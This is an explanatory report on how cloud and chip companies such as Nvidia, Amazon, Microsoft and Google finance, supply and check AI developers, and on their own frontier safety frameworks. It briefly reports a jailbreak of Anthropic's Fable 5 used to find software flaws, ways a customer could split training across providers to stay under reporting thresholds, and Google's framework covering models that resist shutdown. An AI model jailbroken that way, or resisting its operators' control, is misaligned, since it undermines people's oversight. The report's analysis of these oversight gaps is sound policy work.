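# Safety oversight of the cloud and chip companies that supply and finance AI

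## The companies that supply and finance AI computing, and the safety duties at issue

A handful of cloud and chip companies, or infrastructure providers, sell the chips or rent out the data-centre computing used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their best-known customers are developers, the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). Some infrastructure providers are also developers. Safety oversight of infrastructure providers means outside checks on how they handle the dangers that come with their position, such as the theft of a customer's model or the sale of chips to buyers barred by law.

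Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### From chip to model

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Data-centre operators install the chips by the tens of thousands. AI developers often rent computing power from these operators, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the high up-front cost of data centres and to economies of scale. The operators with the most data centres, called hyperscalers, are Nvidia's main customers. They accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in revenue from Nvidia's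 data-centre business in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Google and Amazon design their own alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips and offer them to cloud customers, while Microsoft and Meta are developing chips that they do not yet offer broadly, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Jay Goldberg, then the only Wall Street analyst advising clients to sell Nvidia's stock, still told Axios that the company dominates the market for training, but he thought it was more vulnerable to competition in inference, the running of finished models. Anthropic divides its computing among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

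Amazon Web Services (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%) together held 61% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2026, when it was worth $167.7 billion, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which uses the same data, puts Oracle at 4% and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in AI, at 2%. Two AI developers have entered the top ten as sellers: Elon Musk's SpaceX/xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%.

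These figures are shares of all cloud infrastructure revenue, only about a third of which comes from AI. They also exclude the computing that companies use themselves, which is an important omission for Google. They therefore don't measure each company's share of the capacity to train frontier models.

### Four roles

A company in this market can supply chips or computing, finance its own customers, develop models, and host or distribute models that other companies built. Amazon does all four. It rents computing to Anthropic, owns part of that company, trains its own Nova models, and sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. In the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of its shares to the public), Anthropic called the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows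 more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

| Company | Supplies | Finances | Develops | Hosts or distributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and complete systems | OpenAI, Anthropic, smaller AI clouds | Nemotron, Cosmos | Hugging Face, once the purchase closes |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, own chips | Anthropic | Nova | Claude and open models |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Models that compete with Claude | Claude |
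| Google | Cloud computing, own chips | Anthropic | Gemini | Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | | | Whatever customers run on rented machines |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | | | Whatever customers run on rented machines |

Nvidia is new to the last column because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website where developers publish open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Next Web reported the purchase in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (September 2026). In its November results, Nvidia still described an agreement to acquire the company, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). If the deal closes, the largest seller of AI chips will also run a main distribution channel for models that compete with its own.

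### Money paid and money announced

Reports on AI financing add together cash that a provider has already paid for shares, promises that take effect only if the customer meets a target, and guarantees under which the provider pays only if the customer defaults. On 5 August 2026 Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia was weighing more than $750 billion in AI investments, financing deals and partnerships. That total covered proposals, and only part of it was capital that Nvidia itself would put at risk.

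Nvidia's accounts support a smaller number. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, the company spent $58 billion on stakes in other companies, up from $5 billion in the same months a year earlier, and it reported $118 billion of guarantees, according to Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang's exit?* (2026). Together these come to $176 billion, less than a quarter of the headline figure, and most of that is guarantees that Nvidia may never have to pay. Its holdings were by then worth $109.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Under a further scheme, six financial firms would raise over $500 billion for AI computing, and Nvidia would have the option to back up to $125 billion, according to *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026). The scheme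 rests on non-binding memorandums, according to *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026).

Nvidia's plans for OpenAI have changed considerably since 2025. Nvidia originally committed up to $100 billion, which it would release as each gigawatt of its systems went into operation, Dataconomy (2025) reported. (Data-centre builders measure capacity in electrical power; the plan was for at least 10 gigawatts.) Nvidia soon cautioned in a quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement, according to the market-news aggregator AllMind AI. *Nvidia's $40B AI equity spree raises new questions*, an article on a minor news site, puts the OpenAI investment at $30 billion. That figure is less reliable than those from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia has certainly signed guarantees, capped at $105 billion, for OpenAI's leases on a campus in Ohio.

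The size of Nvidia's tie with xAI is less clear. Dataconomy included xAI, OpenAI and Intel in a group of Nvidia deals worth over $120 billion, most of which was the OpenAI plan. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* noted that Microsoft renewed its long-standing partnership with OpenAI in October 2025.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon had invested about $18 billion before the IPO and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, dependent on performance targets. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy a further $10 billion of shares and Microsoft $1 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google's purchase counts towards its earlier commitment.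 The shares generally carry no votes, though an investor can still gain influence by contract.

### A circular deal in numbers

Circular financing is a deal in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is an example in which the sums on both sides are public. Amazon has paid or promised up to $33 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The deal is only partly circular, because even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money at Amazon, that would cover at most 30% of the commitment. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, lenders and other investors.

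Amazon also earns a fee when it resells Claude. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that cloud companies collected about 16 cents on each dollar of such sales in 2025. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic as well, a stake worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

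If Anthropic speeds up, Amazon sells computing beyond the minimum, collects more fees and holds a more valuable stake. Anthropic gets the revenue it needs to meet its commitments, but it also has to compete for more capacity, some of it from companies that sell rival models.

If Anthropic slows down, it still owes Amazon the minimum payments, so Amazon's orders are safe for as long as Anthropic can pay. But Amazon's fees would shrink and its stake in Anthropic would lose value. A fall of one tenth from the offer price would take about $16 billion off that stake, more than an average year of minimum purchases. Anthropic would have less income and the same bills. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that growing five times a year, when the company had planned for ten, would mean bankruptcy.

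He was talking about a misjudgement of demand, but a developer that slows down for safety faces the same bills. Anthropic has done this on a small scale, disclosing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It can afford a pause of that length. Of the roughly $900 billion it owes in purchase commitments and leases, about $71 billion fell due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the IPO and its side deal raised more than that. A slow-down of several years would be harder to afford, since the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

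Nvidia carries its risk differently, by guaranteeing OpenAI's leases on the Ohio campus. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* reports how Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described the arrangement. OpenAI takes 20-year leases on a site that will house Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively, and each generation of that equipment could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in sales. If OpenAI grows, it replaces the equipment several times. If it defaults on the leases, Nvidia must pay up to the $105 billion ceiling, which falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Kress regards the exposure as modest. She expects AI labs to make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year and says other customers could use the capacity if one partner cut back, Fortune (2026) reported. That holds if one developer slows down alone, but if many did so together, there would be fewer customers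 to take over the machines. In a glut, according to Axios, Nvidia would face weaker chip prices, slower orders, and losses on its guarantees and investments.

These deals bias the supplier's judgement about safety. A provider that cut off a reckless customer would lose orders, fees and some of the value of its stake in that customer. The stake also gives the provider a reason to fear a serious accident, which would lower the share price. But the lost orders are more certain than the losses from an accident, which is a reason to have someone outside the provider's finance department review how it decides.

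### Three practices that need checking

The first practice is how a provider handles its own models. When Google releases a Gemini model or Nvidia releases a Nemotron model, the company faces the same questions as any other developer about what the model can do, what tests it went through and who may use it. Several developers address these questions in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models.

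Security is a separate issue because a developer that trains in a rented data centre leaves its weights on machines that another company runs. Heim and colleagues describe cloud companies as "securers" that help protect weights, training data and trade secrets from theft. Even a developer with careful policies can have its model stolen through a weakness in the cloud company's building or software.

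Another possible duty is the know-your-customer check, which means verifying who a customer is, and who owns it, before or while serving it. Banks do this to catch money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away. Both act as regulatory intermediaries, private companies that check others on behalf of a regulator. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could do the same for AI by keeping records of large customers' use, verifying what kind of work it is, and in some cases refusing service. Most of this seems technically feasible to them because providers already hold billing data and basic information on how customers use the hardware. But finding out what data a model trained on, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data.

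Chip sellers make the same choice, and Congress is examining Nvidia's. US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. On 1 December 2026, congressional committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours about how such chips had got there and his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. She is a former executive of Megaspeed International, which is under investigation for possible breaches of the export rules. Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia complies with the law and that the relationship had not compromised national security. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Jensen Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, without specifically saying that they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about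 national security* (2026). The committees heard Nvidia's general counsel the next day, and Representative John Moolenaar said that his testimony contradicted Jensen Huang's, according to WPXI's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). Both sessions were closed to the public, so these are the lawmakers' accounts.

### Who imposes the duty, on whom, and who checks

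Competition authorities and financial regulators already watch these companies, but for reasons other than safety. A competition authority asks whether Amazon, which can see Anthropic's prices, might favour its own models. A securities regulator asks whether investors have the facts, which is why the sums in the Amazon deal are public. Neither question covers the physical security of data centres. Heim and colleagues also keep competition separate from safety, acknowledging the competition inquiries into cloud companies in the United States and Britain but leaving a full treatment to others. The subjects sometimes overlap. Anthropic told investors that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest that harm its access to computing, and a developer short of computing may have less to spare for safety work.

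Safety duties differ in who imposes them, who must meet them, and who checks compliance. If a state requires cloud companies to verify their customers, the companies check the customers, but that requirement alone does not establish who checks the companies. Under a frontier safety framework, the provider imposes the duty on itself and may also be the only one to judge whether it has complied.

The answers are fuller for Nvidia's exports. The US government imposes the rules, Nvidia must follow them, and the Commerce Department approves sales. When Nvidia announced its own committee to oversee compliance, on 17 November 2026, Congress was already asking where the company's chips had gone, according to The Straits Times' *US House committees to quiz Nvidia ex-CEO Jensen Huang Dec 1*.

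Other fields have worked on the third question for longer. Companies hire external auditors to test whether their controls work, and an auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it. Regulators use designation to formally place a named firm under stricter rules because of its size or importance. The International Monetary Fund regularly reviews each member country's economic policy, a process called economic surveillance. It cannot make most governments follow its advice, and it uses the term "traction" for how much the advice influences policy anyway.

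## How infrastructure providers check developers and customers

Most of what cloud companies check concerns payment, hacking and export law rather than AI safety. The main reason to think they already police safety is that they can cut off anyone who rents their machines, and a few have done so. A provider learns little about a developer's model when the developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, and much more when the developer places a finished model in the provider's catalogue for the provider to run and sell.

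| Channel | What sets it off | What the provider sees | What it can do | Whether the public learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use terms | A complaint, press report or security alert | Account and usage records, rarely the customer's content | Warn, investigate, limit service | Rarely |
| Know-your-customer check | A new account or an order for a large cluster | Identity, payment details, sometimes ownership | Refuse the customer or report it | Rarely |
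| Review before hosting | A plan to add a model to the catalogue | The model's answers, and its weights if it is open | Reject, delay, filter or retrain the model | Often an announcement without results |
| Suspension of service | Evidence of a breach, or a government order | Whatever the investigation turned up | Disable an account or particular services | Occasionally |
| Investment rights | A financing round or a major company decision | Plans and finances, sometimes the technology itself | Advise, negotiate, withhold later money | Mostly not |

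### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues describe four ways a cloud company could support a regulator: securing the models on its machines, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by limiting service. They judge each against the tools providers had in early 2024.

Providers protect the building, hardware and network, while customers handle security for their own staff, data and access rules. If both do this well, Heim and colleagues expect them to keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups.

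They rated record keeping highly feasible, since providers already do it for their own purposes. After an accident, the records could help investigators trace a harmful system to whoever built it. A provider could keep the records private unless it received a warrant, or a regulator could require it to report very large training runs as they happen.

Providers can probably confirm who a large customer is, recognise a large training run and estimate how much computing it used, but they cannot see the training data or the developer's safety tests. Confidential computing may eventually change this by letting a customer prove a single fact about its data or tests without revealing the rest. Providers can easily close an account, and often do, but to pick out one dangerous model among the programs on a customer's rented machines, they would have to read the customer's code or data.

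A provider can therefore find out fairly easily that a customer has trained a large model. It is much harder to find out whether the customer checked if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and this matters more for safety.

Even recognising a training run involves some guesswork. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside internet. In six interviews, commercial providers indicated that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. Classifiers trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. However, researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers' jobs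 are more varied.

Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose combining methods: the customer declares what a job is for, software compares the declaration with the measurements, and staff follow up the doubtful cases.

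Changes in training have since made classification harder. The paper treats reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored, as part of a later stage of refinement on smaller datasets. Developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning, much of it to generate the attempts, which can look from outside like ordinary use of a finished model. The paper's scheme also has a weaker legal basis now, because it was built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

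### Counting the computation

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how many operations a customer has used. In the simplest version the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that peak they actually reach (utilisation), and by the time in seconds. Take a customer that rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them at 40% of their peak. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

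50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

That is just above 10²⁶, the level at which the Biden order required developers to report a training run. But the provider knows some of these inputs better than others.

| Input | Value in the example | How the provider knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | From the order and the bill |
| Time | 60 days | From the bill, though the chips may have stood idle for part of it |
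| Peak speed per chip | 10¹⁵ operations a second | From the chip's specification, if it knows which number format the customer used |
| Utilisation | 40% | By estimate, unless it reads the counters built into the chips |
| Share spent on one model | All of it | By estimate, from the pattern of work or the customer's declaration |

A small error in the utilisation estimate changes the answer here. At 38% utilisation, the total drops to 9.85 × 10²⁵ operations and the customer has nothing to report. The provider can be more certain of the maximum. At 100% utilisation, the same chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the customer can't have used more than that in the same number format. The maximum is most useful for ruling customers out, since anyone whose maximum is below the threshold needs no further attention.

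A provider can narrow its estimate of how many operations a customer ran by measuring power draw, traffic between machines, and the flow of data in and out of the chips' memory. Even good measurements give only an upper limit on the operations used for any one model, because some of them may belong to other work.

In their paper's illustrative example, Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would require around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed chip speed. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations over the same period and at the same utilisation, so about 38,000 chips would be enough.

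A customer could also stay below a threshold by dividing the work among providers. If the customer in the example moved to a second provider after 30 days, each provider would count only about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. At 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, this customer would pass the threshold in 58 days, and the first provider could notice that long before the customer left.

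Some developers own the machines they use. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to this internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it is not a customer. Google would then report on its own work on Gemini, and someone outside the company would have to check the figures.

### Knowing the customer, and Microsoft's licensing proposal

Providers already hold their customers' names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, but customers can fake much of this information. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers apply the "enhanced due diligence" used by banks to the very few customers who can afford a frontier-scale cluster. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on a customer and whoever ultimately owns it. This kind of check might reveal that a sanctioned company is behind a new account, but it would not assess the safety of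 the customer's models.

In the foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, first published in May 2023, the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that guardrails for AI should not be left to technology companies alone. The third of the paper's five proposals to governments was a legal framework with separate rules for AI applications, the models behind them, and the data centres they run on. Microsoft wanted governments to license the operators of data centres that run the most powerful models. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet security and safety requirements and know its customers.

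A licence, unlike a duty to check customers, would have put the provider's own practices under government review. It would also have suited Microsoft, since a large company can afford the cost of qualifying more easily than a small rival.

The US government took up only the part about customers. Biden's order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report any that trained a very large model. American developers were to report their own training runs. The government could make a provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

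In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, however small. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, had already criticised such broad checks as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and damaging to US providers' competitiveness. Commerce had not finalised the rules when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI a year later. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI data centres to be licensed.

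### Cutting off a customer

The large cloud companies all have acceptable-use terms and can cut off service to customers that break them. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers add conditions on AI development to these terms, which they could do without waiting for a law. The best-known recent suspension, however, was over surveillance.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 had stored a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had announced in May that a review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it opened a second review. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

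According to Smith, the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including figures for the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and did not look at the ministry's content. Heim and colleagues had identified records of this kind as ones that providers already hold, and here they were enough for Microsoft to act on. But Microsoft had held such records all along, and learned what to look for only from journalists with inside sources.

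Microsoft published the outcome and continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. If a competitor takes the customer, a suspension may do little more than delay it. The case also concerned what a customer did with storage and finished AI services, so it is poor evidence that Microsoft would act against a developer for training a model carelessly.

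### Models in the provider's catalogue

Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's model catalogue and Google's Vertex AI sell access to models from many companies. Heim and colleagues excluded such services from their definition of a compute provider. These services deserve separate treatment because a provider that runs the model itself can test it extensively before listing it, add filters, and withdraw it later. If the model is open, the provider also has its weights.

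Microsoft added R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to its catalogue on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released it. Microsoft said R1 had undergone red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), automated assessments and security reviews, but gave no results. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain what the changes were.

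Microsoft tested another company's model and, by its own account, altered it, so the scrutiny was real. To judge how demanding it was, an outsider would need to know what counted as a failure and which models, if any, Microsoft has turned away.

Commercial terms can put pressure on such reviews. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which its staff described in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model launched on the partner's cloud. One cloud company's "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers.

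A provider with the first kind of clause could in theory delay a release that worried it. But it negotiated the clause so that it could sell the newest model from the first day, and each extra week of testing would cost it revenue. The delay would also hold up the developer's own launch.

### Amazon's warning about Anthropic

The closest case in 2026 to a provider restricting a developer on safety grounds came in June, when the US government, rather than a provider, restricted Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos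 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns about the models' security with senior officials that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, The Straits Times). The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy's conversations had prompted the order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). An Amazon spokesman told the Journal that governments quite often ask for the company's advice on security risks, and that it does not share the details.

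Anthropic understood the government to be worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would let people use Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in software. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

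Some supporters of export controls on AI also objected. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", since it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users.

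If the accounts of Jassy's role are right, Amazon warned officials even though doing so put its own money at risk, since it is a large shareholder in Anthropic and earns fees from reselling Claude. But Amazon also sells competing models, and it has not published what it told officials or how it learned of a problem, so outsiders can't tell how sound the warning was. A private conversation of this kind also gives the developer no procedure for answering the claim before an order arrives.

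### What investors obtained

Investors have other ways to influence a developer. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024. At least one agreement allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies used such rights to varying degrees.

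Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person was a director of both companies. When Microsoft gave up the observer's seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and regular meetings would ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". The two companies have also had a joint safety board, which is closer to a real check on models than any of the rights the FTC staff listed.

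Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. The documents also describe access to model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. An investor with that access could know more about a developer's safety work than any regulator does, but the interest recorded in the documents is commercial. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build frontier models itself.

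Exclusivity could give a provider more influence over safety. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. A developer with a single source of computing can't easily ignore that supplier's objections, but it also can't easily leave if it distrusts the supplier's security.

The FTC's documents also suggest that cutting off a partner might cost a provider less than it seems. One cloud company reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner could not raise enough money to pay. It could presumably do the same after cutting off a partner it considered dangerous, at least while demand for computing remained strong.

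The FTC staff sorted the main terms of these partnerships into five groups: equity and revenue, influence and exclusivity, spending commitments, shared resources, and new products. Safety conditions, such as a right to withhold money from a developer that skipped a dangerous-capability test, are not among them. This is only weak evidence that the agreements have no such conditions, since the FTC was studying competition and blacked out confidential passages before publishing. The study also doesn't cover later agreements, which account for most of the money now involved.

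### After a chip is sold

Chip sellers have less control over their customers than cloud companies do. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines at any time, which Heim and colleagues consider more precise and adaptable than controls on chip exports. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip to someone else's data centre, it generally can't see what the buyer trains on it. Export rules require Nvidia to screen buyers by identity and location, so a careless developer in a permitted country would pass.

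Nvidia's financing could give it more influence, because some of the money depends on later events. But the public conditions on that financing, and on Google's funding of Anthropic, concern data-centre capacity, rent and performance targets. Either company could also make its funding conditional on a developer following its own frontier safety framework, but no such clause is publicly known.

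## What infrastructure providers promise and do about their own AI models

A cloud company trains, tests and approves its own AI models, so it lacks even the distance it can claim when reviewing another developer's model. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers these four frameworks and eight others. Oracle and CoreWeave, which mainly rent out machines, are not on METR's list.

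### The four frameworks

| Company | Severe risks covered | What triggers stricter treatment | Who approves a release | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Tests show that a model has reached a "critical capability threshold" | Senior leadership | Hired testers and academics; METR commented on the draft |
| Google | The same, plus manipulation and models that resist human control | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | An internal governance body | METR, in a pilot risk assessment |
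| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Microsoft rates the risk high or critical | Company executives | Outside testers, promised in 2023 |
| Nvidia | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 | The head of the business unit, or a committee | No outside reviewer named |

Amazon defines its thresholds by what a model would let someone do. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it could teach a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the cyberattack threshold if it would let a person with roughly undergraduate knowledge find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It reaches the third threshold if it could fully replace human researchers in building frontier models that pose severe risks.

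Amazon tests each frontier model twice, first to find the most it can do and then to check whether its safeguards hold. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president of the team that built the model, who has the most at stake in its launch. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch, and nobody outside Amazon can overrule the decision.

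The weapons and cyber thresholds also depend on what other companies release. Amazon counts only the help that a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through part of the work, Amazon's model adds less help and is less likely to cross the threshold. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company measures its models this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

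Amazon says that it tests models during training, but its main promise is to hold back a dangerous model from public release. It says much less about using such a model inside the company. The promise covers only models that Amazon develops, so it doesn't apply to Claude or the many other models that Amazon sells through Bedrock. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Amazon likewise answered only for its Nova models.

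Amazon has published evidence that it uses the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) reported the company's tests of what was then its most capable model and found it safe to release. Amazon ran the assessment under its own rules and announced the result itself, but publishing it gives outside experts something to criticise. In July 2026 Amazon was scaling back Nova Premier and several other models to concentrate on a new frontier model (eWeek, *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, 2026). The new model will be a harder test of the framework, because a finding that it had crossed a threshold would be more likely and more expensive for Amazon.

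Microsoft and Google similarly test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards if they find any, and leave the decision to people inside the company. Version 3.0 of Google's framework also covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down, a danger absent from Nvidia's list of hazards.

Outside evaluators assess these companies' AI models mostly by invitation. METR lists Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but not Microsoft or Nvidia. It could test only what the companies chose to give it access to. Google and Nvidia have since signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors.

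### Nvidia's risk score, step by step

Unlike the others, Nvidia's framework assigns every AI product a number. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that applies from August 2025. Nvidia rates a model from 1 to 5 on each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the model's overall level.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
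|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, or no particular industry | Object detection, translation | Answers requests only | Engineers record test results |
| 2 | Finance, education, manufacturing | Text generation, speech synthesis | Predictable agent | The same |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Unpredictable agent | Engineers also record safeguards, with periodic review |
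| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, or many "distinct" capabilities | Acts alone under human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by the business-unit leader |
| 5 | None listed | Many "undefined" capabilities | Acts without the user's approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Suppose Nvidia builds a text generator for hospitals that people use through a web page. The model would score 3 for its use, 2 for its capabilities and 1 for its autonomy, so its overall level would be 3. Engineers would document the safeguards, and no senior manager would have to approve the release. If Nvidia sold the same model to an army, its overall level would rise to 4, and the head of the business unit would have to approve the release.

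The framework gives Nvidia's AI ethics committee as an example of an "independent committee" at level 5. "Independent" may mean independent of the team building the product, which is worth having. But the committee is still part of the company, and Simkin and colleagues do not specify who sits on it or whether the chief executive can overrule it.

A general-purpose language model belongs at level 4 if it has a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities and at level 5 if it has a wide variety of "undefined" ones. Language models usually have both, since their makers know of many abilities and keep discovering others. Nvidia gives no test for telling distinct capabilities from undefined ones, though the answer decides whether the model goes to the committee.

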